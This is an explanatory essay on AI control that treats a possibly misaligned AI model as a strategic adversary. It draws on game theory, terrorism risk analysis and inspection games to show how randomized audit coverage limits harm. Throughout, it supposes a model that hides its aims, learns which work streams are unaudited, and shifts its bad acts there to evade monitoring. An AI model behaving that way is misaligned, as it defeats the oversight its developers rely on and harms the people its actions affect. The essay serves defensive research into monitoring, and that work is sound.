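# Modeling a misaligned AI model as a strategic adversary rather than a fixed threat rate

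## Fixed threat rates and opponents who adapt

AI control is the part of AI safety research that tries to keep harm low even if the AI model in use is misaligned, meaning that it pursues objectives its developers and users did not intend. It relies on safeguards around the model, such as having people or other models check its output, using software to restrict what it can access, and auditing some of its past actions. Alignment research instead tries to give the model the right objectives. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, says control deserves funding as well because current alignment methods cannot ensure that AI systems act safely as they grow more capable.

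The problem centers on an untrusted model, meaning one that is capable enough to be useful and to cause harm, and whose aims nobody has verified. Such a model may well be harmless, but good behavior in testing is not enough to establish that. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI and national security from a Washington think tank, recounts an experiment with an agent trained to run obstacle courses and reach a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right of the course. When researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. It had learned to go right, and as long as the coin stayed in the same place, nobody could have distinguished that from learning to fetch the coin.

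A more capable model might also recognize that its objectives differ from the intended ones and hide this. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of technical safety research, therefore treats the control of systems that may actively undermine attempts to control them as a separate problem. One line of work it lists uses humans together with weaker, "relatively trusted" systems to monitor smarter untrusted ones.

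An evaluation of safeguards tries to estimate how much harm would get past them if the model were trying to cause it. UK AISI describes a control evaluation as a red-team/blue-team game in which one side plays the misaligned model and the other runs the defenses. CNAS urges national security agencies to hold such exercises and to give the red team the access a real model would have, such as reading and sending email or opening code repositories. The results bear on whether to use a model at all. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the blogger miclchen observes that Anthropic's sabotage risk reports lean heavily on "control arguments", in which a developer grants that the model may have worrying capabilities and argues that the safeguards would detect and prevent harmful acts. Such an argument requires at least a rough estimate of the harm that remains. That estimate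 depends on an assumption, easily made without noticing, about how the model behaves when the safeguards change.

### Two ways to write the expected loss

Suppose that a bad act can land on any of several targets. A target might be a code repository, a batch of data or simply one category of task. For target i, write aᵢ for the probability that a bad act lands there, mᵢ for the probability that the safeguards miss it, and hᵢ for the harm it does if they miss. The expected loss is the product of the three, summed over the targets:

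L = Σ aᵢ · mᵢ · hᵢ

The defender, the party that allocates protection, controls the middle term. Coverage, cᵢ, is the probability that someone inspects target i. Real inspectors sometimes overlook things, but if we assume for simplicity that they don't, the chance of a miss is 1 − cᵢ.

A planner who assumes a fixed threat rate treats the aᵢ as constants. They may come from incident logs, from tests or from expert judgment. Wherever they come from, they stay where they are when the defenses change:

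L(c) = Σ aᵢ · (1 − cᵢ) · hᵢ

The other assumption is that the model chooses its bad acts after learning something about the defenses. Each attack probability then becomes a function of coverage, and of the whole list of coverages rather than of cᵢ alone, since heavy inspection in one place can send bad acts to another:

L(c) = Σ aᵢ(c) · (1 − cᵢ) · hᵢ

On paper this is a small change. It alters what an extra hour of auditing is worth, though. With fixed rates, each unit of coverage added to target i changes the loss by −aᵢhᵢ, and that is the end of the calculation. With an adaptive model the change is −aᵢhᵢ plus a correction, Σⱼ (∂aⱼ/∂cᵢ)(1 − cⱼ)hⱼ, for the bad acts that the new coverage pushes around. If the model moves to another target, method or time, which is displacement, the correction can be positive and can swallow the whole saving. If the model refrains altogether, which is deterrence,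 the correction is negative and auditing does more good than the planner expected. (Once refraining is an option, the attack probabilities no longer add up to one, and L is a loss per opportunity instead of a loss per bad act.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry illustrates the distinction with a traveler who has to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second has falling rocks that give a 10% chance of death, and the third has cobras that give a 20% chance. Rocks and cobras don't behave differently when someone studies them, so the traveler can watch for a while, estimate the dangers and choose. If an armed pursuer is on the far bank, those estimates are no longer enough, because any good reason for picking a particular bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there.

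A misaligned model does not necessarily adapt to defenses. The agent that ran past the coin had the wrong objective, but its errors depended on where the coin lay and would have occurred at the same rate under any inspection scheme, so a fixed threat rate would describe it quite well. To adapt, a model needs some knowledge of the defenses and a reason to act on it. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic that people who tamper with training data would know an auditing scheme in full, but they note that such attackers can often learn parts of it, such as which samples or annotators tend to get a second look. An untrusted model working inside a company could plausibly pick up similar regularities, though experiments are needed to determine how far current models do so.

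### One auditor, two streams of work

Suppose a company uses an untrusted model on two streams of tasks. An undetected bad act does 10 units of harm in stream A and 4 in stream B. The company has one unit of perfect auditing, which is enough to inspect all of A, all of B, or each of them part of the time. Of the bad acts on record, 20% were in A and 80% in B.

The fixed-rate planner calculates that a unit of auditing on A prevents 0.2 × 10 = 2 of expected loss per bad act, while a unit on B prevents 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. Every hour of auditing prevents more loss on B, so the planner assigns all of it there. The auditor catches every bad act in B and misses the 20% that occur in A, so the planner forecasts a loss of 2.0 per bad act.

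If the model notices that nobody inspects A, it can move all its bad acts there, and each one then does 10 units of damage, five times the forecast. Inspections of B now find nothing because the model no longer misbehaves there, so anyone reading the log would conclude that the policy had worked. The auditor may not discover the mistake until the damage in A comes to light some other way.

A planner who takes this possibility seriously looks for a division of the auditing that leaves the model nothing to gain by moving. Let c be the coverage of A, so that B gets 1 − c. A bad act in A then costs 10(1 − c) on average, and one in B costs 4c. Raising c lowers the first figure and raises the second, and the larger of the two is as small as it can be where they meet:

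10(1 − c) = 4c, so c = 10/14 = 5/7

With coverage of 5/7 on A and 2/7 on B, the expected loss is 20/7, or about 2.86, whichever stream the model picks.

| Coverage of A and B | Loss if the bad act is in A | Loss if it is in B | Loss at the past rates (20% A, 80% B) | Loss if the model picks the worse stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 5 | 2 | 2.60 | 5 |
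| 5/7 and 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 |

This pattern is general. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited resource among sites when the benefit of protection is linear, as it is here. The best policy is to concentrate the resource where it has the most impact when the threat is chance, but to spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategic opponent.

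Golany and colleagues add that neither solution matches the common practice of allocating in proportion. In the two-stream example, the cautious split is proportional to harm, 10 to 4, but only because there are two streams and one auditor. If there were a third stream with a harm of 1, a proportional rule would give it a fifteenth of the auditing, although a model trying to cause as much harm as possible would not choose that stream even if it were unaudited. The worst case would rise to 3.33, whereas leaving the third stream unaudited would keep it at 2.86.

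If the model keeps misbehaving at the old rates whatever the company does, the 5/7 and 2/7 split loses 2.86 per bad act, while auditing B alone would have lost 2.00. The extra 0.86 is fairly large, at 43% of the original forecast, but the split reduces the loss by 7.14 if the model adapts.

A company that does not know whether its model adapts can compare the two plans by expected loss. Let p be the probability that the model adapts. Auditing only B has an expected loss of 2 + 8p, while the cautious split loses 2.86 whether or not the model adapts. The two are equal when p is about 0.107, so in this example an 11% chance that the model adapts is enough to justify the cautious split. Because every quantity here is linear, no intermediate plan does better than both. Different harms or logs would change the threshold, but it will be low wherever the fixed-rate plan leaves a high-harm target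 unprotected.

### The same example as a game

Game theory describes a situation like this by its players, the strategies each can choose, and the payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. Here the players are the defender, who can audit A or B, and the attacker, who can act in either. The attacker is whoever chooses whether, where and when to do harm. Suppose for now that the attacker's payoff is the harm done and the defender's payoff is the negative of that number. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

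A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the defender audits B, the attacker's best response is to act in A. If the attacker acts in A, the defender's best response is to audit A. The attacker then does better in B, so the defender returns to auditing B, and the cycle repeats. No pair of definite choices is therefore stable. The traveler and the pursuer face the same problem when they choose bridges.

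The solution is a mixed strategy, which picks actions at random with chosen probabilities. The cautious split is one, since the auditor chooses at random before each inspection and picks A with probability 5/7. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone. By the same reasoning, the attacker's strategy must leave the defender nothing to gain by shifting the auditing. If a is the probability that the attacker acts in A, this requires 10a = 4(1 − a), so a = 2/7.

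A model that cares only about doing as much harm as possible would commit 71% of its bad acts in B, even though each does less damage there, because the auditor is usually checking A. In the company's log, 80% of bad acts are in B. This fits a model with a fixed leaning toward B, but it fits almost as well with a strategic model whose defender had been auditing mostly A, and nobody could reliably tell the two apart from a few dozen incidents. If the model is strategic, a planner who treats the log as a set of fixed rates and moves the auditor to B removes the audits that were keeping the model out of A.

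### Moving first

AI control researchers already describe their problem as a game in which the defender moves first. In game theory, a player commits by fixing a strategy first, in a way the other player can learn and rely on. Kim and colleagues propose borrowing the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to randomized coverage and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. Airport police and air marshals have used such games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues consider it conservative to assume that the attacker observes the defender's strategy, since a policy that holds up when part of it leaks is likely to hold up in milder conditions too.

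In the two-stream example as it stands, the defender is no worse off for moving first. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) notes that in finite two-player zero-sum games, the main solution concepts give the same answer whether one side commits in advance or both choose at once. The company could publish its coverage of 5/7 and 2/7 and still lose 2.86 per bad act.

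Zero-sum payoffs are a strong assumption about what the attacker wants, however. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that real security problems are seldom zero-sum, because an attacker may care about things that matter little to the defender, such as the cost of mounting an attack. If the model in our example only wants to get some bad act through, and does not mind in which stream, it will attack whichever stream has less coverage. A defender who knows this can commit to covering A slightly more than half the time. The model then attacks B, and the loss is barely above 4 × 1/2 = 2.0.

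If both sides choose at once, the defender still divides the auditing equally in equilibrium, but the attacker now acts in A two times in seven, and the loss rises back to 2.86. Commitment therefore reduces the loss here by 0.86 per bad act. Korzhyk and colleagues give the general rule that a defender who can commit does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, provided that an attacker with two equally good options takes the one the defender prefers. The defender can usually ensure this with a small adjustment, such as the "slightly more than half" above.

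The gain depends entirely on being right about the model's aims. If the model does want to do harm, an even split lets it cause an expected loss of 5 in stream A. Nobody has verified an untrusted model's aims, so relying on an assumption about them is risky, which is a good argument for the 5/7 and 2/7 split. That split makes the expected loss the same in both streams, so the loss doesn't depend on why the model picks a stream or how well it calculates. A defender who understood an attacker's mistakes could do better still.

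The plan works equally well if the model knows the odds, but the outcome of each draw must stay secret. A model that could see where the auditor was about to look would act in the other stream. Randomizing would then be useless, and the company could do no better than audit A every time and accept a loss of 4. Hiding the draw therefore reduces the expected loss by 1.14 per bad act.

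## Terrorism risk assessment after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials had to decide whether to model terrorists as a fixed hazard. The government merged 22 federal agencies into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and Congress urged the new department to work with the national laboratories to assess threats. Brown and Cox (2011) recount in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the laboratories proposed probabilistic risk analysis, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts split a possible disaster into a chain of events, assign each event a probability, and weight the outcomes by severity.

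### A formula from reactors and floods

The probabilities usually come from historical failure data and expert judgment, according to Kardes and Hall's *Survey of Literature on Strategic Decision Making in the Presence of Adversaries* (2005). The method works especially well for floods. Engineers estimate how often a river will reach a given flow, how likely the levee is to fail at that level, and how much damage the flood would do. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces this kind of calculation back to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames, and judges DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art. Even for floods, people's behavior can make the estimates wrong. One of the deeper uncertainties the review lists is that better protection encourages building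 on the floodplain, which raises the damage when a flood does come.

For terrorism the three factors became threat, vulnerability and consequence. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, write the formula as

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and C is the loss if it succeeds. This is the product aᵢ · mᵢ · hᵢ from the auditing example under other names. Nobody in the dispute that followed objected to multiplying three numbers. They disagreed about where P(A) comes from, and whether it stays put when the defender does something.

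### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive called for regular assessments of the biological weapons threat, and the Department of Homeland Security produced its first in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by expected deaths. The analysts used an event tree, a diagram in which each event branches into its possible outcomes and each outcome leads to the next event. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives its probability.

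The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes each of the tree's 17 stages. They included how often terrorists would attempt an attack, which of eight kinds of target they would choose, how they would obtain, produce and transport the biological agent, and whether the authorities would intercept them. In theory, an agent could have as many as 350 million paths, based on as few as 5,448 distinct probabilities, which experts supplied. A terrorist's choice of target was therefore a chance event in the tree, like a valve failure in a reactor.

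DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, to review its risk assessment. The council's committee wrote in 2008 that, for an intelligent opponent, the probability of choosing a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Terrorists watch the country's preparations and keep adjusting their tactics to exploit any weakness, whereas the assessment looked at past events. The committee also found mathematical mistakes and a great deal of needless complexity, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS corrected it.

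One of its complaints was that DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the 28 figures added up to 1, and had not published the total. If a new defense halved the risk from every agent, the published figures would not change. If a vaccine against one agent drove terrorists to another, the figures would change, but a reader could not tell whether the country had become any safer.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* outlines replacements. In the simplest, analysts keep the tree but model each terrorist choice as a decision instead of a chance event, and assume that the terrorist picks whatever does the most expected damage. Another has three steps: DHS invests in defenses, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and DHS limits the damage with whatever it has bought. The council's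 committee admitted that this was very conservative, and pointed out that a terrorist who wants something other than maximum deaths would leave DHS better off than the model predicts.

DHS (2008) disputed the review before it was published. It said that its experts had considered the terrorists' intelligence and objectives when they estimated probabilities, and that one committee member had conceded at a meeting that this was possible. It also called the proposed attacker unrealistic, because a terrorist group could hardly be sure of choosing the worst biological attack when the US government, after a decade of modeling, could not always predict the consequences of one. Predicting an attack, it argued, depends on the damage the terrorists think they will do. This objection is fair, since planning for an all-knowing attacker has drawbacks, as the auditing example showed. But it applies to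 only one model of the attacker's decision, and DHS's own tree did not model that decision at all.

### What the attacker finds out

In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argues that the formula's three inputs are subjective and ambiguous, and that it ignores correlations between them. Cox also argues that the resulting risks cannot be summed across targets, and that planners cannot use the scores to work out how best to divide a budget.

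Multiplying the probability of an attack by a site's vulnerability can misstate the risk when the two are correlated. Suppose that a site has no guard on half of all days, and that analysts expect an attack with a probability of 50%. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance of a successful attack, but if the attacker comes only when the guard is away, the chance is 50%. Analysts could avoid this mistake by estimating how vulnerable the site is on the days when an attacker would come. The National Research Council accepted in 2010 that such conditional estimates could in principle deal with this dependence. It still called the product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because the product cannot represent feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes the others.

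Brown and Cox extend the argument in three steps. They first point out that vulnerability depends partly on the attacker's patience. An attacker who waits until success is almost certain will attack less often than one who accepts even odds, but a larger share of those attacks will succeed. The probability of success given an attack is therefore not well defined until the analyst specifies what would prompt the attack.

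A risk estimate can change what the attacker does. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the list. An attacker who expects the defender to be ready for the top two, and doubts that the bottom two would work, picks the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker saw it. A less confident attacker might use the list as advice and try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would come true. In neither case does the forecast's accuracy measure the experts' skill.

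Keeping the estimates secret would prevent both problems, but not the third, which is that the attacker may do its own research. Brown and Cox illustrate this third problem with two attack plans. Everyone agrees at the outset that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and the attacker wants only to succeed. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000.

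If the attacker has to choose on the information that everyone shares, it chooses B, and the defender should put everything there. Now suppose that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it won't, so the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected deaths are then:

- Defending only B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000
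- Splitting the budget: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

With no defense at all the figure would be 720,000, so defending B saves 540,000 lives and splitting saves 576,000. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans and who picks A if both would work. Extending the calculation to that case gives this table of expected deaths:

| Defense | Attacker does no research | Attacker tests B | Attacker tests both |
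|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense whose worst case is least bad. Here that is the split. However, if the only doubt is whether the attacker can test B, the split has lower expected deaths only when the chance of that exceeds 62.5%, far above the 11% threshold in the auditing example. If the attacker might be able to test both plans, the split becomes much more attractive. How much a defender should hedge therefore depends on how much the attacker might plausibly know, and the example shows only that some hedging is sometimes justified.

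Research by the attacker raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%, so the numbers in the last column do not support Brown and Cox's conclusion that this is the lowest-risk case for the defender. They reason that an attacker who learns that neither plan will work does not attack, which happens 28% of the time, but the attacks this prevents would have failed anyway.

Their other numerical example concerns a log of past attacks. In it, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so a planner would defend against A. The attacker knows something that the log does not record, namely who carried out each attack. Elite teams had succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, ordinary members in 5% and 10%. B was the easier attack for both groups, and looked harder only because the elite teams had nearly always done A. Defending A pushes everyone toward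 B, and each group's success rate roughly doubles. (The 91% rests on just 11 attacks, so a real attacker should not be too sure of it either.)

### Metal detectors and hijackings

Invented examples can prove a method unsafe, but they can't show whether terrorists really do switch. The best-known measurement is in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), by the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler. They took quarterly counts of transnational terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988, separated by type of attack, and looked for changes when governments introduced new defenses. One of these defenses was screening airline passengers with metal detectors, which became standard at US airports in January 1973.

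Their statistical model predicted each type of attack from the recent history of all types. They added a term that switched on at the date of a new policy. The term measured any drop in hijackings beyond what the model predicted, and it could also measure a simultaneous rise in another type of attack.

Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but kidnappings, other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose. Enders and Sandler found a similar shift with embassies, where fortification eventually reduced the seizure of buildings but increased assassinations. A government that judged the detectors by hijackings alone would have overestimated their benefit. The detectors may still have been worth the money, because a hijacked airliner can put hundreds of people at risk and a kidnapping usually involves far fewer. To find out, one would have to weight the incidents by harm, as the formula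 does with C.

The study has no control group, so other events at about the same time could explain part of the result. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba signed an agreement on punishing hijackers, which probably accounts for some of the fall in hijackings but is less likely to explain the rise in kidnappings. Incident counts also cannot show that the same groups switched from hijacking to kidnapping. Still, the pattern is what displacement would produce, and a model with fixed attack rates cannot produce it.

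### Can experts allow for adaptation?

Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt. They defend probabilistic analysis by arguing that a probability is a statement of belief, so an intelligence analyst can form one about a terrorist just as an engineer can about a machine. Experts estimate the probabilities given current defenses and revise their estimates when the defenses change. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a judgment about a natural hazard.

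The history of intelligence estimates also makes a good case for stating probabilities as numbers. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favor, but the State Department had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds. When Kent asked his co-authors what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

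In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) respond to a letter from Ezell by arguing that analysts cannot account for what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. Their example of two attack plans, A and B, helps to judge who is right. An expert who knew that the attacker could test plan B would give B a 60% chance of being chosen and a 100% success rate, and A a 40% chance and a 30% success rate. With these numbers, the formula gives the correct decision, which is to split the budget. An expert who didn't know about the test would get the wrong answer, however well calibrated. The error comes more from missing information than from the formula, and robust optimization doesn't avoid it entirely, since somebody still has to list what the attacker might have found out.

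Estimating the probabilities again after each change, as promised, would also be difficult in practice. A planner choosing among ten possible defenses needs to know how terrorists would respond to each one before spending the money. This requires ten new sets of probabilities, and the 2006 assessment already required thousands of probabilities for a single agent. Ezell and colleagues also concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary has noticed a particular defense and is adjusting to it. They suggest showing decision-makers the revised risks alongside the baseline instead of replacing it. This is sensible, but the planner still has to guess which of the two to believe.

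Most people in the dispute had a stake in its outcome. Bennett, a coauthor of the defense, had managed the DHS assessment, and Brown had sat on the committee that condemned it. DHS relied on a poll of specialists, the *Summary of Risk and Decision Analysis Expert Polling* (2008) by Ezell and VonWinterfeldt, to argue that the field was divided. It surely was, but disagreement among specialists doesn't show that the attack probabilities were any good.

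### Deriving the attack probabilities

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced in 2009, draws on both positions. The defender still ends up with a probability for every attack, as Ezell and colleagues want. But the defender calculates it from a model of the attacker's decision instead of asking an expert for it directly, so the probability is an output, as the committee wanted.

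Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, set out the steps. Suppose that the attacker will choose whichever action a has the highest expected value:

V(a) = Σ_d π(d) · Σ_s p(s | d, a) · u(a, s)

Here π(d) is the attacker's belief that the defender has chosen defense d, p(s | d, a) is the attacker's estimate of the chance of outcome s, and u(a, s) is the value the attacker places on that outcome. Rios and Rios Insua consider it unrealistic to assume, as game theorists often do, that both sides know all these quantities, because each side in terrorism tries to conceal information. In their method, the defender describes its uncertainty about each quantity with a probability distribution, draws a value from every distribution, and works out what an attacker with those values would do. The defender repeats this thousands of times and takes the share of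 draws in which the attacker chooses a as the probability of attack a.

In one example, DHS must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all US flights, and hijackers cannot tell whether it has done so. One simulated attacker might think there is a 50% chance of marshals, and that a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with them and 70% without, which gives an overall chance of success of 40%. If it values success at 80, failure at 0 and staying at home at 20, hijacking is worth 32, so it goes ahead. Another attacker might differ only in being 90% sure of marshals. Its estimated chance of success is then 16% and hijacking is worth 12.8, so it stays at home.

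The defender then chooses the option with the higher expected value. In the example, marshals cut the real chance that a hijacking attempt succeeds from 80% to 10%. On the defender's scale, a flight without a successful hijacking is worth 100 without marshals and 80 with them, because marshals are costly. A successful hijacking is worth 10 without marshals and 0 with them. If an attempt is certain, the expected values are 72 with marshals and 28 without. If there will be no attempt, they are 80 and 100. Marshals are worth having when the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, so the defender only needs the simulation to show whether the probability is above that threshold.

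The attacker's belief about the defender, π(d), is hard to model because it may depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua model as many of these levels as the available intelligence supports, then use a distribution that expresses ignorance and check whether changing that distribution alone alters the conclusion.

Experts still have to guess. In the marshals example, they assign a probability of 0.8 to the threat coming from one class of attacker and 0.2 to it coming from another. But these guesses are about attackers' aims and beliefs, and a group's aims are less likely than its choice of target to change because DHS has bought a vaccine. The same estimate of aims can therefore be used to evaluate many possible defenses. A defender can also account for more than one motive. Suppose the untrusted model in the auditing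 example might want either to do as much harm as possible or just to get some bad act through. The cautious split then beats the even one whenever the first motive has a probability above 2/7.

Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, compared event trees, decision trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, game theory and combinations of these on a single problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material. They examined what each method assumes and which probabilities it needs. Asking experts directly for the distribution of attackers' decisions proved complex, mainly because the experts must account for how attackers adapt to the defender's decisions. Adversarial risk analysis and related methods break that judgment into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts when the defense changes. Merrick and Parnell's preference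 for these methods is unsurprising, since Parnell had chaired the committee that reviewed the DHS assessment. Their comparison used illustrative examples, which can reveal a method's assumptions but cannot establish how well it predicts real attackers.

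## Inspectors, offenders and an AI auditor

Adversarial risk analysis models the attacker's decisions but assumes that a defense, once in place, works as intended. Many safeguards depend on someone who decides every day whether a check is worth the effort. When offenses are rare, most checks find nothing, so an inspector may start to skip them, which lowers an offender's chance of being caught. An inspection game models the inspector's and the offender's decisions together.

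The study of inspection games began with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, showed how to spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Others later applied the idea to tax audits, fare dodging, pollution and the safeguards that stop countries from diverting nuclear material to weapons. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes quality control because it involves no strategic adversary. A factory inspector, unlike a treaty inspector, faces something close to a fixed threat rate.

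In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that an offender weighs the gain from an offense, g, against the punishment, p, multiplied by the chance of being caught, c. The offender commits the offense if g is greater than cp. Only the product of c and p matters, and raising a fine costs much less than hiring police, so Becker concluded, in Spengler's summary, that penalties should be as high as possible and detection effort as low as possible. Becker's offender adapts, but c is a constant, so the model assumes a fixed inspection rate, whereas the planners in the last section assumed a fixed threat rate.

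### Why neither side can settle

The political scientist George Tsebelis objected that police officers calculate too. Tsebelis named the mistake of treating a rational opponent as a force of nature the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, analyzed crime as a game between criminals and the police. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, write this game with four numbers. Besides g and p, they use k for the cost of an inspection and r for the inspector's reward for catching an offense. The offender's payoff comes first in each cell:

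| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Offend | g − p, r − k | g, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

The punishment exceeds the gain, and the reward exceeds the cost of inspecting. If the inspector always inspects, the offender does better to comply. Inspecting someone who always complies costs k and earns no reward, so the inspector stops. The offender then does better to offend, which makes inspecting worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

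As in the two-stream auditing example, the equilibrium is mixed, and each player's odds leave the other indifferent. If the inspector inspects with probability c, offending is worth g − cp on average and complying is worth 0. The two are equal when

c = g/p

If the offender offends with probability s, an inspection is worth sr − k, which is zero when

s = k/r

Each player's rate depends only on the other player's payoffs, so the punishment p appears in the formula for the inspection rate but not in the one for the crime rate.

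### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the game with AI models on both sides. A solver answers a prompt, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a thorough check. The solver receives a reward r_A if the check finds an aligned answer or if there is no check, and a lower reward r_M if the check finds a misaligned one. Misaligned answers also bring an extra payoff, Ω, the temptation, which stands for whatever in ordinary training favors a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance.

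The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a misaligned answer, loses r_fp if the answer turns out to be fine, and pays r_audit for every check. At the mixed equilibrium,

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

aligned rate = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose the temptation is 2 and the reward gap, r_A − r_M, is 10. The equilibrium audit rate is then 2/10, or 20%. At that rate, the solver gains 2 from a misaligned answer and loses an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it has no reason to prefer misaligned answers to aligned ones. If a catch is worth 9 to the auditor and the other two costs are 1 each, the aligned rate is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 80%.

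Now suppose the company doubles the reward gap to 20. If audits stayed at 20%, the solver would lose 4 on average for each misaligned answer and gain only 2, so it would stop giving misaligned answers. But the auditor loses 2 each time it checks an aligned answer, so it would then audit less. The rates balance again only when audits have fallen to 10% and 80% of answers are aligned, the same share as before.

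| Change | Audit rate | Aligned answers | Misaligned answers that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Reward gap doubled to 20 | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Temptation halved to 1 | 10% | 80% | 18% |
| Cost of an audit halved to 0.5 | 20% | 85% | 12% |
| Reward for a catch raised to 19 | 20% | 90% | 8% |

The harsher penalty halves the amount of auditing and lets slightly more misconduct through, which is the paradox of penalties. The third row is perhaps more surprising, because better alignment training would also halve the temptation. Unless the training removes the temptation completely, the auditor audits less and the rate of misconduct stays the same.

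The result depends on the inspector's payoffs not changing with the penalty. If a heavier penalty also makes a catch more valuable to the inspector, r rises, k/r falls, and crime falls with it. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies of criminal justice and concluded that severity may affect offending after all. Rauhut and Junker note that some field studies find that punishment reduces crime and others find no effect. A null result would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that offenders ignore penalties or that police enforce less when penalties rise.

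### Thieves and inspectors in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants earned money in a quiz, and the computer then made half of them inspectors for all 30 rounds. Each round, it formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief could take money from the other thief's account, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one potential thief and could pay 5 points to check for theft, and earned 10 points for detecting one.

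The punishment was 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. One experiment began with the low punishment and the other with the high one, so that the effects of practice or boredom could not be mistaken for an effect of punishment. The formulas predict an inspection rate of 5/6 (83%) under the low punishment and 5/25 (20%) under the high one, and a theft rate of 5/10 (50%) under both. The table gives the range of the middle half of the rounds in each condition.

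| | Predicted | Low punishment first | High punishment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low punishment | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high punishment | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low punishment | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high punishment | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when punishment was severe, as Tsebelis had argued, but the drop was 10 to 20 percentage points instead of the predicted 63. Theft fell by about 20 points, although the equilibrium predicted no change. Agarwal and colleagues summarize three other laboratory studies in much the same way, including Rauhut's *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009) and *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015). In their summary, higher punishment reduces inspection, and offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

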